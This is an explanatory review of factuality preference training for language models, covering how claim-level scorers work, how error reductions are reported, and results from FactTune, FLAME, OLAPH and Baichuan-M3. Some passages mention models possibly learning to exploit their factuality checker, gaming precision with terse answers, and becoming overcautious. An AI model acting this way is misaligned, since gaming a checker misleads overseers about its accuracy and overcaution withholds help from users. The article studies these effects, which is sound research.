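# How far factuality preference training reduces errors in long answers, and how well the gains generalize

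## How errors in long answers are counted and used in training

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent, multi-paragraph answers that often mix true statements with false ones, which researchers call hallucinations. Factuality preference training tries to reduce hallucinations by changing the model itself. The model answers the same question several times, an automatic checker scores each answer for accuracy, and further training makes the model more likely to give the more accurate answers. This process needs no human labels, and the trained model answers questions without the checker.

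Developers usually apply this kind of training late, after pre-training a model on a large body of text and running supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between answers. These comparisons normally reflect which answers people, or other models standing in for them, rate as more helpful. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that rewards of this sort often favor longer and more detailed answers, which contain more false claims. Factuality preference training also uses comparisons but ranks answers by accuracy, so it requires a way to tell which of two long answers is more accurate.

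### Splitting an answer into claims

A grader can mark the answer to "What year did the Titanic sink?" right or wrong, but a biography makes many claims, some of which may be true and others false. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that biographies from three commercial systems averaged between 26 and 41 separate pieces of information, and that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. If a single error makes an answer wrong, almost every long answer is wrong, and a biography with two-thirds of its facts correct gets the same score of zero as one with only a tenth correct.

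Their scorer, also called FActScore, splits the text into short statements, each carrying one piece of information. "She was born in Ghent in 1902" becomes two claims, one about the place and one about the year. The score is the share of claims that a chosen source (Wikipedia, for biographies) supports. Human fact-checkers did this first, at about $4 per biography. In the automatic version, one language model splits the text, a search program fetches Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model answers "True" or "False". For each of the three systems, the best-fitting variant came within two percentage points of the human score. The human checkers could also mark a fact as irrelevant to the person, and the published human scores count such facts as errors. The automatic version has no such label, so it can count a true but irrelevant statement as correct.

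Biographies are easy to check because nearly every statement in them is a verifiable claim about one person with one Wikipedia page. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) to check answers to questions on many subjects. *HalluLens* (2025) describes the standard set-up as GPT-3.5 working with Google Search results. A claim such as "He moved there in 1931" is useless as a search query, so SAFE has the language model rewrite each claim to make sense on its own. The model then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, but Song, Kim and Iyyer found in *VERISCORE* (2024) that this step also removes some relevant claims.

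Song and colleagues built VeriScore to avoid the rewriting and to handle text that is only partly factual. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of an event or state with enough detail to identify it, and skips advice, opinion and figures of speech. The extracting model reads each sentence with its neighbors and can replace pronouns with names while extracting claims. VeriScore then compares each claim with up to ten Google results but does not test relevance. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary measure, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims.

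A claim counted as unsupported may still be true. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted under 3 percent, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent. VeriScore treats inconclusive claims the same as contradicted ones, so a true but obscure fact can count as an error.

### From claims to scores

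Write T for the total number of claims in an answer and S for the number of supported ones. Precision is the supported share, the error rate is one minus precision, and the error count is simply T − S. Precision alone is easy to exploit, because, as Huang and Chen (2024) point out in *FactAlign*, a model can score very high by making only the one statement it is surest of. Most studies therefore add some measure of how much the answer tells the reader. Proper recall would need a list of everything worth saying about the subject, which nobody has, so a target number of claims K stands in for it:

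$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low, and it is zero when S is zero. K varies considerably between papers. *HalluLens* gives results for SAFE at K = 64 and K = 178. Huang and Chen use K = 100, though their printed formula has T where the recall formula above has S. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims across all the models under test, so K changes with the set of models. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, consider K semi-arbitrary and report S itself, which they call "detail level".

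Suppose a biography of a fictional sculptor makes 20 claims, of which 14 are supported. The error count is 6, precision is 70 percent and the error rate is 30 percent. The FActScore would be 70 percent. (The original version also penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts, but this one has 20.) At K = 20, recall is 14/20 and F1 is 0.70. At K = 64, recall drops to 0.22 and F1 to 0.33, and at K = 178, F1 is 0.14. When the number of supported claims, S, is no larger than K, F1 equals 2S/(T + K), where T is the total number of claims, so a larger K lowers the score for the same text.

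The total of 20 claims would also depend on the scorer. If two of the six unsupported claims are remarks about how moving the sculptures are, VeriScore would not extract them, and precision would be 14/18, or 78 percent. If instead two of the supported claims are about the history of Ghent, SAFE would drop them, and precision would be 12/18, or 67 percent.

Now let a training method change this biography, and let its developers announce that errors fell by half. Several quite different answers would fit.

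| Biography | S | T | Error count | Error rate | F1@20 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Half as long, same mix | 7 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Three unsupported claims deleted | 14 | 17 | 3 | 18% | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Three unsupported claims corrected | 17 | 20 | 3 | 15% | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Twice as long, still six errors | 34 | 40 | 6 | 15% | 0.92 | 0.65 |

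The error count halves in the three middle rows, although one of them has no fewer errors per sentence than before. The error rate halves in the last two rows, although the longest biography contains as many errors as before. A drop of 15 percentage points halves the error rate of a model that starts at 30 percent, but cuts it by only a quarter for a model that starts at 60 percent.

Papers report reductions in error in different ways. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, give their headline results as relative falls in the error rate. Chen and colleagues give theirs as a fall of 23.1 percentage points, averaged over six test sets. In the same experiment, their model's mean error rate fell from 55.0 to 31.9 percent, a relative fall of 42 percent, and the mean number of unsupported claims per answer fell from 22.1 to 10.8, a relative fall of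 51 percent.

Studies usually compute precision for each answer and then take the mean, so a reader cannot calculate mean precision from the mean claim counts. For example, the untrained model of Chen and colleagues averages 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims, which would give a precision of 52 percent, but its mean precision is 45.0 percent. Studies also need a rule for refusals. Min and colleagues average only over the prompts that a model answers, and they note that a model may score higher by abstaining often. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give an answer with no claims a precision of zero.

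### From scores to training

Tian and colleagues introduced the basic method, now known as FactTune. For their biography experiment, they had a model write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people, sampling at random so that the ten differed. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a smaller model checked them against Wikipedia, as in FActScore. Tian and colleagues then formed all 45 possible pairs from each person's ten biographies and, in each pair, marked the one with the higher share of supported claims as preferred. They dropped ties, which left at most 13,320 pairs. They then ran supervised fine-tuning on the sampled answers and preference training on the pairs. A variant without Wikipedia turns each claim into a question, has a model answer it 20 times, and uses the share of the most common answer as the score.

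Both answers in a pair come from the model itself, and this seems to matter. In a pilot study with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lin and colleagues took the preferred answers from a copy of the model that could use retrieved documents. Those answers were more accurate, but training on them lowered the model's FActScore on biographies to 23.5, compared with 41.6 for pairs drawn from the model's own unaided answers. They argue that a model trained to produce facts it does not know learns to make up similar claims.

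The rule for choosing pairs also varies. Lin and colleagues use only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, and discard the pair if the two differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. For their offline comparison, Chen and colleagues use the pair with the widest gap in precision, provided the gap exceeds 0.1 and the lengths differ by no more than about a tenth. They need the length condition because training on many pairs in which a much shorter answer wins would teach a model to be brief. For example, a second draft of the sculptor's biography, half as long and with 9 of its 10 claims supported, would beat the first by 90 percent to 70 despite having five fewer supported claims.

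The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to imitate the preferences and then trained the language model against it. DPO adjusts the language model directly, to minimize this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{h(y_w)}{h(y_l)}\right)\right],\qquad h(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}$$

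Here x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. 𝒟 is the collection of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns to answer y, and π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy from before training. The ratio h(y) measures how much more or less likely an answer has become, and the loss compares this ratio for the two answers in a pair. The constant β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the negative logarithm turns a value near 1 into a small loss.

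At the start, the two models are identical, so h equals 1 for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.63 with β = 0.1. Rafailov and colleagues show that each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

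The formula does not account for which of the 20 claims were wrong or how far apart the two scores were, so an answer that wins by 71 percent to 70 gets the same label as one that wins by 90 to 70. Because the probabilities cover every word of an answer, training can also change anything that tends to accompany accuracy in the pairs, such as length or a drier tone.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer instead of pairs of answers. Huang and Chen apply it to factuality by calling an answer desirable when its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. The sculptor's biography has an F1@100 of 0.23 (0.31 with the recall printed in their paper), so it counts as undesirable despite its 70 percent precision. They also label single sentences, accepting a sentence only if every claim in it has support,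 which gives the model some indication of where an answer went wrong.

Fixed data have another drawback, which is that the model changes during training while the answers it learns from do not. Huang and Chen deal with this by drawing fresh samples over three rounds. Online reinforcement learning goes further and scores new answers throughout. In the version of Chen and colleagues, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, the model writes four answers to a prompt, and training favors those that beat the group's average reward. The reward is

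$$\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu\cdot J$$

where J is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Their main model has λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the sculptor's biography would earn 14/21, or 0.67, plus 0.1 if the judge liked it. Scoring this often requires a fast checker, and Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

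### The test sets

The same few collections of prompts recur throughout this literature, sometimes in slightly different selections.

- FActScore biographies: requests for a biography of a named person, 183 with human labels and a further 500 without.
- LongFact: 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, by the count of *Beyond Precision* (2026), which GPT-4 wrote to call for answers of several paragraphs; many studies use a subset of 250.
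- Alpaca-Fact: the 241 fact-seeking requests that Lin and colleagues picked out of about 800 general user instructions.
- FAVA: 141 knowledge-heavy prompts from mixed sources, also in Lin and colleagues' selection.
- SimpleQA: short factual questions, with each reply graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted; Amatya and colleagues use the first 1,000.
- TruthfulQA: 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common human misconceptions.

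Tian and colleagues report that their training more than halves the error rate on biographies. But Amatya and colleagues trained one model with each of five later methods and found almost no gain over the same model without that training. The dispute is over whether the published gains reflect better accuracy or come from shorter answers and lenient scoring, and whether they extend to subjects, short questions and larger models outside the original experiments.

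## The case for large gains on biographies and medical questions

This line of work began in November 2023, when Tian and colleagues reported that FactTune had cut errors by 58 percent on biographies and 40 percent on medical questions. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, two open models from Meta, and trained a separate model for each task. For biographies, they trained on 296 well-known people and tested on 59 others. For medicine, they used 150 common conditions for training and 50 for testing, with six questions about each, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" Six sampled answers per question gave up to 13,500 training pairs, about as many as for biographies. Llama-1 generated the sampled answers, apparently including those used to train Llama-2.

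The experiments compared FactTune with the same model after SFT alone, and with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had tuned on human preferences for conversation. They also included two methods that intervene while a model is writing. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with correct facts, and DoLa contrasts the predictions of the model's different layers. The table shows the results for Llama-2, with the number of claims averaged per answer. FActScore was used to rank the training pairs except in the rows marked "confidence".

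| Llama-2 model | Biographies: supported | Unsupported | Precision | Medical: supported | Unsupported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| SFT, then ITI | 18.50 | 5.75 | 76.0% | 10.97 | 4.06 | 73.0% |
| SFT, then DoLa | 13.41 | 5.84 | 69.6% | 9.72 | 4.38 | 69.0% |
| SFT, then FactTune | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |
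| SFT, then FactTune (confidence) | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then FactTune | 19.94 | 4.06 | 83.1% | 9.38 | 5.25 | 68.2% |
| Llama-2-Chat, then FactTune (confidence) | 20.91 | 4.84 | 81.2% | 10.34 | 5.69 | 64.5% |

After FactTune, the average biography had about five more supported claims and three fewer unsupported ones than after SFT, so the drop in errors did not come merely from making fewer claims. Medical answers also improved on both counts, though they gained less than one supported claim per answer. No other method applied to the SFT model improved both counts in both tasks.

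The test subjects did not appear in training, so the model cannot have learned the facts about them there and must have made better use of knowledge it already had. Tian and colleagues built on earlier findings that a model's uncertainty is a fairly good guide to where it is wrong, and aimed to make the model act on that uncertainty. Their sample Llama-1 biographies of the director Greta Gerwig illustrate the change. The SFT version includes two false claims, that she attended the San Francisco Art Institute and that she received a Tony nomination. The FactTune version drops both and adds her correct birth year, but it also wrongly credits her with a best-actress Oscar nomination for *Lady Bird*, which she directed but did not act in.

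### Where the 58 and 40 percent come from

Both headline figures compare the FactTune model with Llama-2-Chat. On biographies, Llama-2-Chat has an error rate of 25.2 percent and the FactTune model 10.5 percent, a cut of 58 percent. On medical questions the rates are 36.4 and 21.7 percent, a cut of 40 percent. But the FactTune model was built from the base version of Llama-2 and went through SFT on short paragraphs of the same kind as those in the test, while Meta trained Llama-2-Chat to handle all sorts of requests. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of ranking answers by accuracy with the effects of all the other differences between the two models.

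This choice of baseline does not inflate the result. Measured from the SFT model, its actual starting point, FactTune cut the error rate by 65 percent on biographies and 41 percent on medical questions. But the SFT model was easy to improve because it had learned to imitate unfiltered samples, including their errors. To see what FactTune adds to a finished chatbot, Tian and colleagues also applied it to Llama-2-Chat itself. The error rate fell by 33 percent on biographies, from 25.2 to 16.9 percent, and by 13 percent on medical questions, from 36.4 to 31.8 percent.

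The medical gain for Llama-2-Chat looks even smaller in the claim counts. After training, the average answer had 0.25 fewer unsupported claims, but also 0.25 fewer supported ones. Dividing the average counts gives a precision of 63.6 percent before training and 64.1 percent after, so nearly all of the improvement depends on calculating precision for each answer and then averaging.

Tian and colleagues used larger test sets, of 125 people and 100 medical conditions, in the version they published at the ICLR conference in 2024, and most of the results changed. The next table gives the relative reduction in Llama-2's error rate in each version.

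| Comparison | Biographies, 2023 | Biographies, 2024 | Medical, 2023 | Medical, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before and after FactTune | 65% | 62% | 41% | 49% |
| Llama-2-Chat against the SFT model after FactTune | 58% | 47% | 40% | 50% |
| Llama-2-Chat before and after FactTune | 33% | 21% | 13% | 13% |

The abstract of the 2024 version reports a 53 percent reduction in the error rate on biographies, but the published precision figures (77.4 and 88.0 percent) give a 47 percent reduction. The abstract may contain a slip, since 53 percent is the share of the error rate that remained. The gains over the SFT model held up well in the larger test, but the gain for Llama-2-Chat on biographies, the better of its two results, shrank by about a third.

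### Checks by people and by GPT-4

FActScore both ranked the training pairs and graded the test answers, so a model could raise its score by learning to write sentences that FActScore tends to accept, whether or not they are true. To rule this out, Tian and colleagues hired people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each checker received an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article, and counted the facts and the errors. The check compared 25 answers from Llama-1 after SFT with 25 from Llama-1 after FactTune.

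| Task | Rated by | SFT | FactTune | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | People | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| Biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| Medical | People | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| Medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

The human ratings confirm all of the biography gain and about two-thirds of the medical one. This is the study's best evidence that the answers became more accurate, and it is hard to attribute to an artifact of the scorer. However, the medical sample seems to have shown an unusually large gain by chance. FActScore measured a gain of 27 points on these answers, but on the full medical test it measured only 8 points for Llama-1 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. The human figure of 18 points may be too high for the same reason. People also did not check answers from the tuned Llama-2-Chat, where the gains were smallest and human ratings would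 have been most useful.

Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the errors in each answer. They plotted its average counts against FActScore's for three models on the two tasks, and the two rose and fell together. The plot has only six points, and GPT-4's counts were rescaled within each task, so it is stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

FactTune also made sentences simpler and more direct, and some biographies gave accurate facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 judged the FactTune answers less conversational than the SFT answers in 77.5 percent of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6 percent of 32 for Llama-2. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 preferred FactTune over SFT for fluency in only 33 percent of 100 samples. The style presumably became plainer because plainer drafts tended to win the factuality comparisons used in training.

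### Ranking by the model's own confidence

The FactTune variant that doesn't need Wikipedia would be the more useful one if it worked equally well, because many subjects have no reliable reference text. Its score measures how consistently a model answers a question about a claim, so a wrong claim can still score high. Suppose a draft gives the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's birth year as 1953, and the model, asked for the year 20 times, gives 1955 in 14 answers and 1953 in six. The claim scores 0.7 even though most of the answers contradict it. The 2024 version adds an alternative called expected confidence, which sums the squares of the shares (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58) and estimates how often an answer drawn at random would be right. Both scores train the model to write about matters on which its answers are consistent.

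On Llama-2 biographies, confidence ranking removed almost as many errors as FActScore ranking, leaving 2.06 unsupported claims per answer compared with 2.00. But the number of supported claims fell slightly, from 12.19 to 11.31, whereas FActScore ranking raised it to 17.06. GPT-4 rated the confidence-ranked answers more fluent than the SFT answers in 75 percent of comparisons, so confidence ranking seems to have avoided the decline in style.

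Medical questions were harder for confidence ranking. In the 2023 experiments, Llama-1's unsupported claims rose from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer after confidence ranking. Supported claims rose faster, from 10.75 to 12.31, so precision still rose slightly, from 63.0 to 64.2 percent. Reporting only precision would have hidden the extra errors. In 2024, Llama-1's medical errors fell, but Llama-2-Chat's rose from 6.69 to 7.21. Errors likely rose because confidence measures consistency, and a model that has learned a medical misconception will repeat it consistently. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) proposes another self-supervised method and cites findings that self-consistency predicts accuracy better than FactTune's confidence score.

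### Small tests and famous subjects

Tian and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, and their tests were small, possibly smaller than the 59 people and 50 conditions suggest. Nearly all the average counts in the 2023 version are rounded multiples of 1/32 (12.19 is 390/32 and 5.19 is 166/32, for example), which would be unlikely unless each average covered 32 answers.

If precision varies between answers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, which is a guess, the difference between two models tested on 32 answers each would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points either way. FactTune's gains over the SFT model, 19 points on biographies and 15 on medical questions, exceed that margin, but its gains over Llama-2-Chat, 8 and 5 points, don't. In the 2024 test, the margin would be around 5 points, and the gains for Llama-2-Chat were 4.7 and 4.8 points.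 Comparing the models prompt by prompt would narrow these margins, so the gains for Llama-2-Chat could well be real, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

The change in Llama-1's baseline is another reason for caution. The SFT model scored 56.8 percent on biographies in the 2023 version and 69.6 percent in the 2024 version, while the FactTune model scored 81.2 percent in both. The reported reduction in error rate therefore fell from 56 percent to 38 percent entirely because the baseline changed.

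Every test subject also had a Wikipedia page, since FActScore needs one, and the people were well known. Training data contains a lot about such people, so a model that writes ten drafts of a biography will usually get some of them mostly right. If the training data contains very little about a local politician or a rare disease, all ten drafts may be poor, and ranking them teaches the model little beyond caution. The FactTune experiments did not test that case.

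### Medical evidence after FactTune

In *OLAPH*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on many more medical questions. They collected nearly 5,000 patient questions from five existing datasets and trained five 7-billion-parameter models, three of them specialized in biomedicine. In each experiment, they trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. A model wrote six answers to each question, and the researchers used an automatic score to sort them into preferred and rejected answers for DPO. The score rewarded accuracy as well as similarity to a reference answer in wording and meaning.

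Their measure of accuracy differs from precision because it checks each answer only against a short list of statements, some of which a good answer must include. The "hallucination" rate is the share of listed statements that the model's answer contradicts, and "comprehensiveness" is the share of essential statements that it covers. A false claim about something outside the list does not affect either score. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for about four-fifths of the questions. Three medical experts compared GPT-4's answers with those of human experts and found them usable, but they did not review the trained models' answers.

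After one round of training, hallucination fell and comprehensiveness rose in all 25 combinations of model and dataset. These are the figures for K-QA Golden, a set of 201 questions answered by medical experts.

| Model | Hallucination before | After | Comprehensiveness before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 50.9% | 35.9% | 51.7% | 64.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 23.7% | 58.2% | 74.1% |
| Meditron | 56.9% | 28.8% | 46.1% | 71.4% |
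| Self-BioRAG | 34.9% | 29.9% | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| BioMistral | 64.6% | 27.3% | 38.6% | 78.4% |

The models that performed worst before training improved the most. Before training, BioMistral answered a question about the antidepressant Lexapro with a rambling story about a father with Crohn's disease. Much of its improvement must have come from learning to answer the question at all, which ordinary SFT can also teach. Self-BioRAG had already been trained on long answers, and its hallucination rate fell by only a seventh.

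A further OLAPH experiment separates the effect of ranking answers by accuracy from that of extra training. Jeong and colleagues varied the weight of accuracy in the ranking and measured comprehensiveness minus hallucination after each stage. With accuracy at full weight, BioMistral scored 38 after SFT and 81 after the first round of DPO. With accuracy left out, it scored 33 at both stages, although its wording still moved closer to the reference answers. Self-BioRAG followed the same pattern. The gains therefore came from ranking answers by accuracy, not from extra training alone. This is useful to know because *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that DPO's gains on questions about medical images were often indistinguishable from those of matched SFT. The absolute OLAPH scores need caution, though, since the main results put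 BioMistral at 51 after the same round, not 81.

Jeong and colleagues also graded the answers with FActScore, which was not used in training. Scores dropped after SFT, then rose over successive rounds of DPO. Their sample answers are less reassuring. When asked whether hydroxyzine is safe to take with the allergy drug Zyrtec, the trained Mistral model misspelled hydroxyzine in several ways and never addressed the combination, yet its answer received a perfect accuracy score of 100.

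The largest recent medical result uses online reinforcement learning instead of fixed pairs. In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 235-billion-parameter medical model and subtracted a penalty from its reward for claims that a search-based checker refuted or could not confirm. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of patient consultations with grading criteria from physicians. Compared with the same model trained without the penalty, refuted claims fell from 4.68 to 2.45 percent and uncertain ones from 3.64 to 2.07 percent, while the overall HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1. The relative reduction is close to FactTune's halving of errors, but fewer than one claim in ten was refuted or uncertain to begin with, so the absolute change is under four percentage points. The test also used a more thorough version of the checker from training, so the model may have learned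 to exploit the checker, a possibility that Tian and colleagues had tried to rule out with human raters.

A simpler version that applied the penalty to every answer reduced hallucinations, but the HealthBench score dropped severely, which Dou and colleagues attribute to excessive caution. Their final version barely penalizes an answer until it does well on the medical criteria, and then phases the penalty in. Without any penalty, the model's hallucination rate climbed during training as its answers became more expansive. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly found that training on HealthBench criteria alone increased both total and incorrect claims and generally did not lower the error rate. A factuality reward in medicine therefore partly limits errors that training for completeness would otherwise add.

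Dou and colleagues also probed which claims the model treats as true. After training with the penalty, 44.9 percent of its refuted claims were ones it treats as true, a higher share than before. They conclude that the training mainly stops the model from contradicting what it has already learned and adds no new knowledge. This fits the FactTune results on unseen subjects, and it implies that errors the model treats as true will survive the training.

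Results from two other studies are more mixed. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used claim-level rewards to train a model to write clinical notes. The notes had fewer omissions and unsupported statements, but GPT-5, as an outside judge, preferred them for completeness and brevity and found minimal difference in factuality. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical system that looks up documents and is trained to be faithful to them. It had the best score for factual support among the models compared but scored below GPT-4o on medical correctness. Even when every claim in an answer has a source, the advice can be wrong for the patient, for instance because it leaves out a warning or applies a true statement to the wrong case, and counting supported claims does not detect such errors.

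## The case for gains on open-ended prompts without loss of helpfulness

FactTune trained one model to write biographies and another to answer medical questions, but people ask a general assistant for almost anything, and they want more than accuracy. A model could raise its precision by giving terse answers or keeping to safe claims, which would make it less useful. Lin and colleagues (2024), Huang and Chen (2024), and Chen and colleagues (2025) each proposed a way to avoid this. All three reported more accurate answers to open-ended prompts with no loss of helpfulness as judged by a version of GPT-4.

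### Sorting out the requests that need facts

FLAME, Lin and colleagues' method, changes both stages of a chatbot's usual training, SFT and DPO. Their baseline kept the ordinary version of both stages and started from the pre-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. Its SFT stage used 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, plus examples of graded answers so that the model could also grade answers itself. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 further instructions and graded them from 1 to 5 on how well they followed the instruction. The best- and worst-graded answers to each instruction became a pair for DPO.

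In FLAME's first step, Lin and colleagues prompted the SFT model to classify the 3,200 instructions by whether answering them would require factual knowledge from Wikipedia. It labeled 1,013 as fact-based, including "Please give me a brief history of coffee" but not "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon." The sorting is rough, since the model also gave that label to a request to solve a cubic equation.

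For fact-based instructions, the SFT stage replaces the human answer with ten answers from the pre-trained model itself, prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers. It does this because human answers, like the retrieved documents in the pilot study by Lin and colleagues, contain facts the model never learned. The pilot study found that training on such facts did harm in both SFT and DPO. Biographies the model wrote with retrieved documents had a FActScore of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for those it wrote unaided, but SFT on the retrieval-aided biographies produced a model that scored slightly lower (35.7) than SFT on the unaided ones (37.9).

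The DPO stage keeps the roughly 18,600 ordinary pairs and adds 4,211 factuality pairs for fact-based instructions. The factuality pairs rank the same sampled answers by the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. These labels are noisy. When Lin and colleagues compared their checker with human annotators on which answers contained more errors, the rank correlation was only 0.34 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation).

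Chen and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably do a similar sorting on WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, so they had Llama 4 write 7,000 new questions instead. FLAME's sorting may therefore work less well on the messier requests that real users send.

### What counts as the baseline

The next table gives FLAME's results. For each test set, it shows the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer, with precision in brackets. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval's 805 general instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to that of the ordinary pipeline (SFT on human answers, then ordinary DPO).

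| Llama-2 70B model | Win rate | Biographies | Alpaca-Fact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 21.1 / 26.8 (44.7%) | 16.7 / 29.0 (38.6%) | 21.2 / 25.8 (54.4%) |
| … then ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 / 35.0 (42.3%) | 22.9 / 34.6 (41.6%) | 28.1 / 26.8 (52.9%) |
| … then DPO on factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 / 23.9 (47.1%) | 17.5 / 19.0 (48.2%) | 20.0 / 15.9 (57.9%) |
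| … then DPO on both kinds of pairs | 51.7% | 23.7 / 30.3 (44.9%) | 23.1 / 28.7 (45.0%) | 27.1 / 23.3 (56.4%) |
| FLAME's SFT | 29.1% | 19.9 / 19.5 (49.5%) | 18.3 / 27.7 (41.4%) | 19.3 / 22.4 (54.2%) |
| … then ordinary DPO | 50.4% | 24.0 / 28.7 (46.3%) | 21.6 / 28.8 (43.9%) | 25.4 / 22.0 (55.0%) |
| … then DPO on both kinds of pairs (full FLAME) | 51.2% | 25.9 / 28.5 (47.9%) | 24.1 / 25.5 (48.7%) | 29.0 / 22.2 (58.9%) |
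| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 (33.2%) | 22.3 / 36.4 (39.3%) | 28.0 / 31.3 (47.5%) |

Compared with the ordinary pipeline, FLAME raised precision from 42.3 to 47.9 percent on biographies, from 41.6 to 48.7 on Alpaca-Fact and from 52.9 to 58.9 on FAVA. The error rate fell by only 10 to 13 percent in relative terms, far less than FactTune's reductions over its SFT model. The number of unsupported claims fell more, by 19, 26 and 17 percent on the three sets, while the number of supported claims rose slightly on all of them, so the model did not gain precision by leaving out true content.

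The size of FLAME's gain on biographies depends on the baseline. Its precision is 5.6 points higher than ordinary DPO's, but part of that gap exists because ordinary DPO lowered precision from 44.7 to 42.3 percent and added eight unsupported claims to the average biography. Compared with SFT on human answers, FLAME gains 3.2 points. Its average biography contains nearly five more supported claims than the SFT model's, but also slightly more unsupported ones (28.5 compared with 26.8).

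FLAME's own DPO stage also lowers precision on biographies, from 49.5 to 47.9 percent, adding six supported claims and nine unsupported ones. It raises precision by 7.3 points on Alpaca-Fact and 4.7 on FAVA. No trained version matched the pre-trained model's precision on biographies. Given five example biographies to follow, that model reached 53.1 percent, though with only 15.3 supported claims per answer. Lin and colleagues suggest this is an instance of the "alignment tax", a loss of accuracy on knowledge tests that earlier researchers observed when training models to follow instructions.

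The table also shows roughly how much each of FLAME's two stages contributes. Changing only the SFT stage and keeping ordinary DPO raises precision on biographies to 46.3 percent, which accounts for 4.0 of the 5.6 points gained. The factuality pairs add the other 1.6. They contribute more on Alpaca-Fact (4.8 of 7.1 points) and FAVA (3.9 of 6.0). Factuality preference training in the strict sense therefore adds about two to five points of precision, and the rest of the gain comes from not imitating human answers to factual questions.

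These scores are somewhat less certain outside biographies because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had carefully studied whether FActScore is valid there. The reward also resembled the test, since both used a Llama model to check claims against retrieved passages.

### The price of accuracy in helpfulness

FLAME's win rate of 51.2 percent means the judge found its answers about as good as those of the ordinary pipeline. With 805 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way, so the result rules out a large loss in that experiment but does not show an improvement. (Amatya and colleagues got only 37.7 percent when they retrained the model.) Scores on two standard tests of other abilities changed little, going from 69.3 to 69.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and from 59.3 to 58.2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

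The model trained on factuality pairs alone made the fewest unsupported claims of any DPO version on all three sets, but its win rate was only 40.8 percent. Lin and colleagues consider it similar to FactTune and conclude that such training improves accuracy but makes models worse at following instructions.

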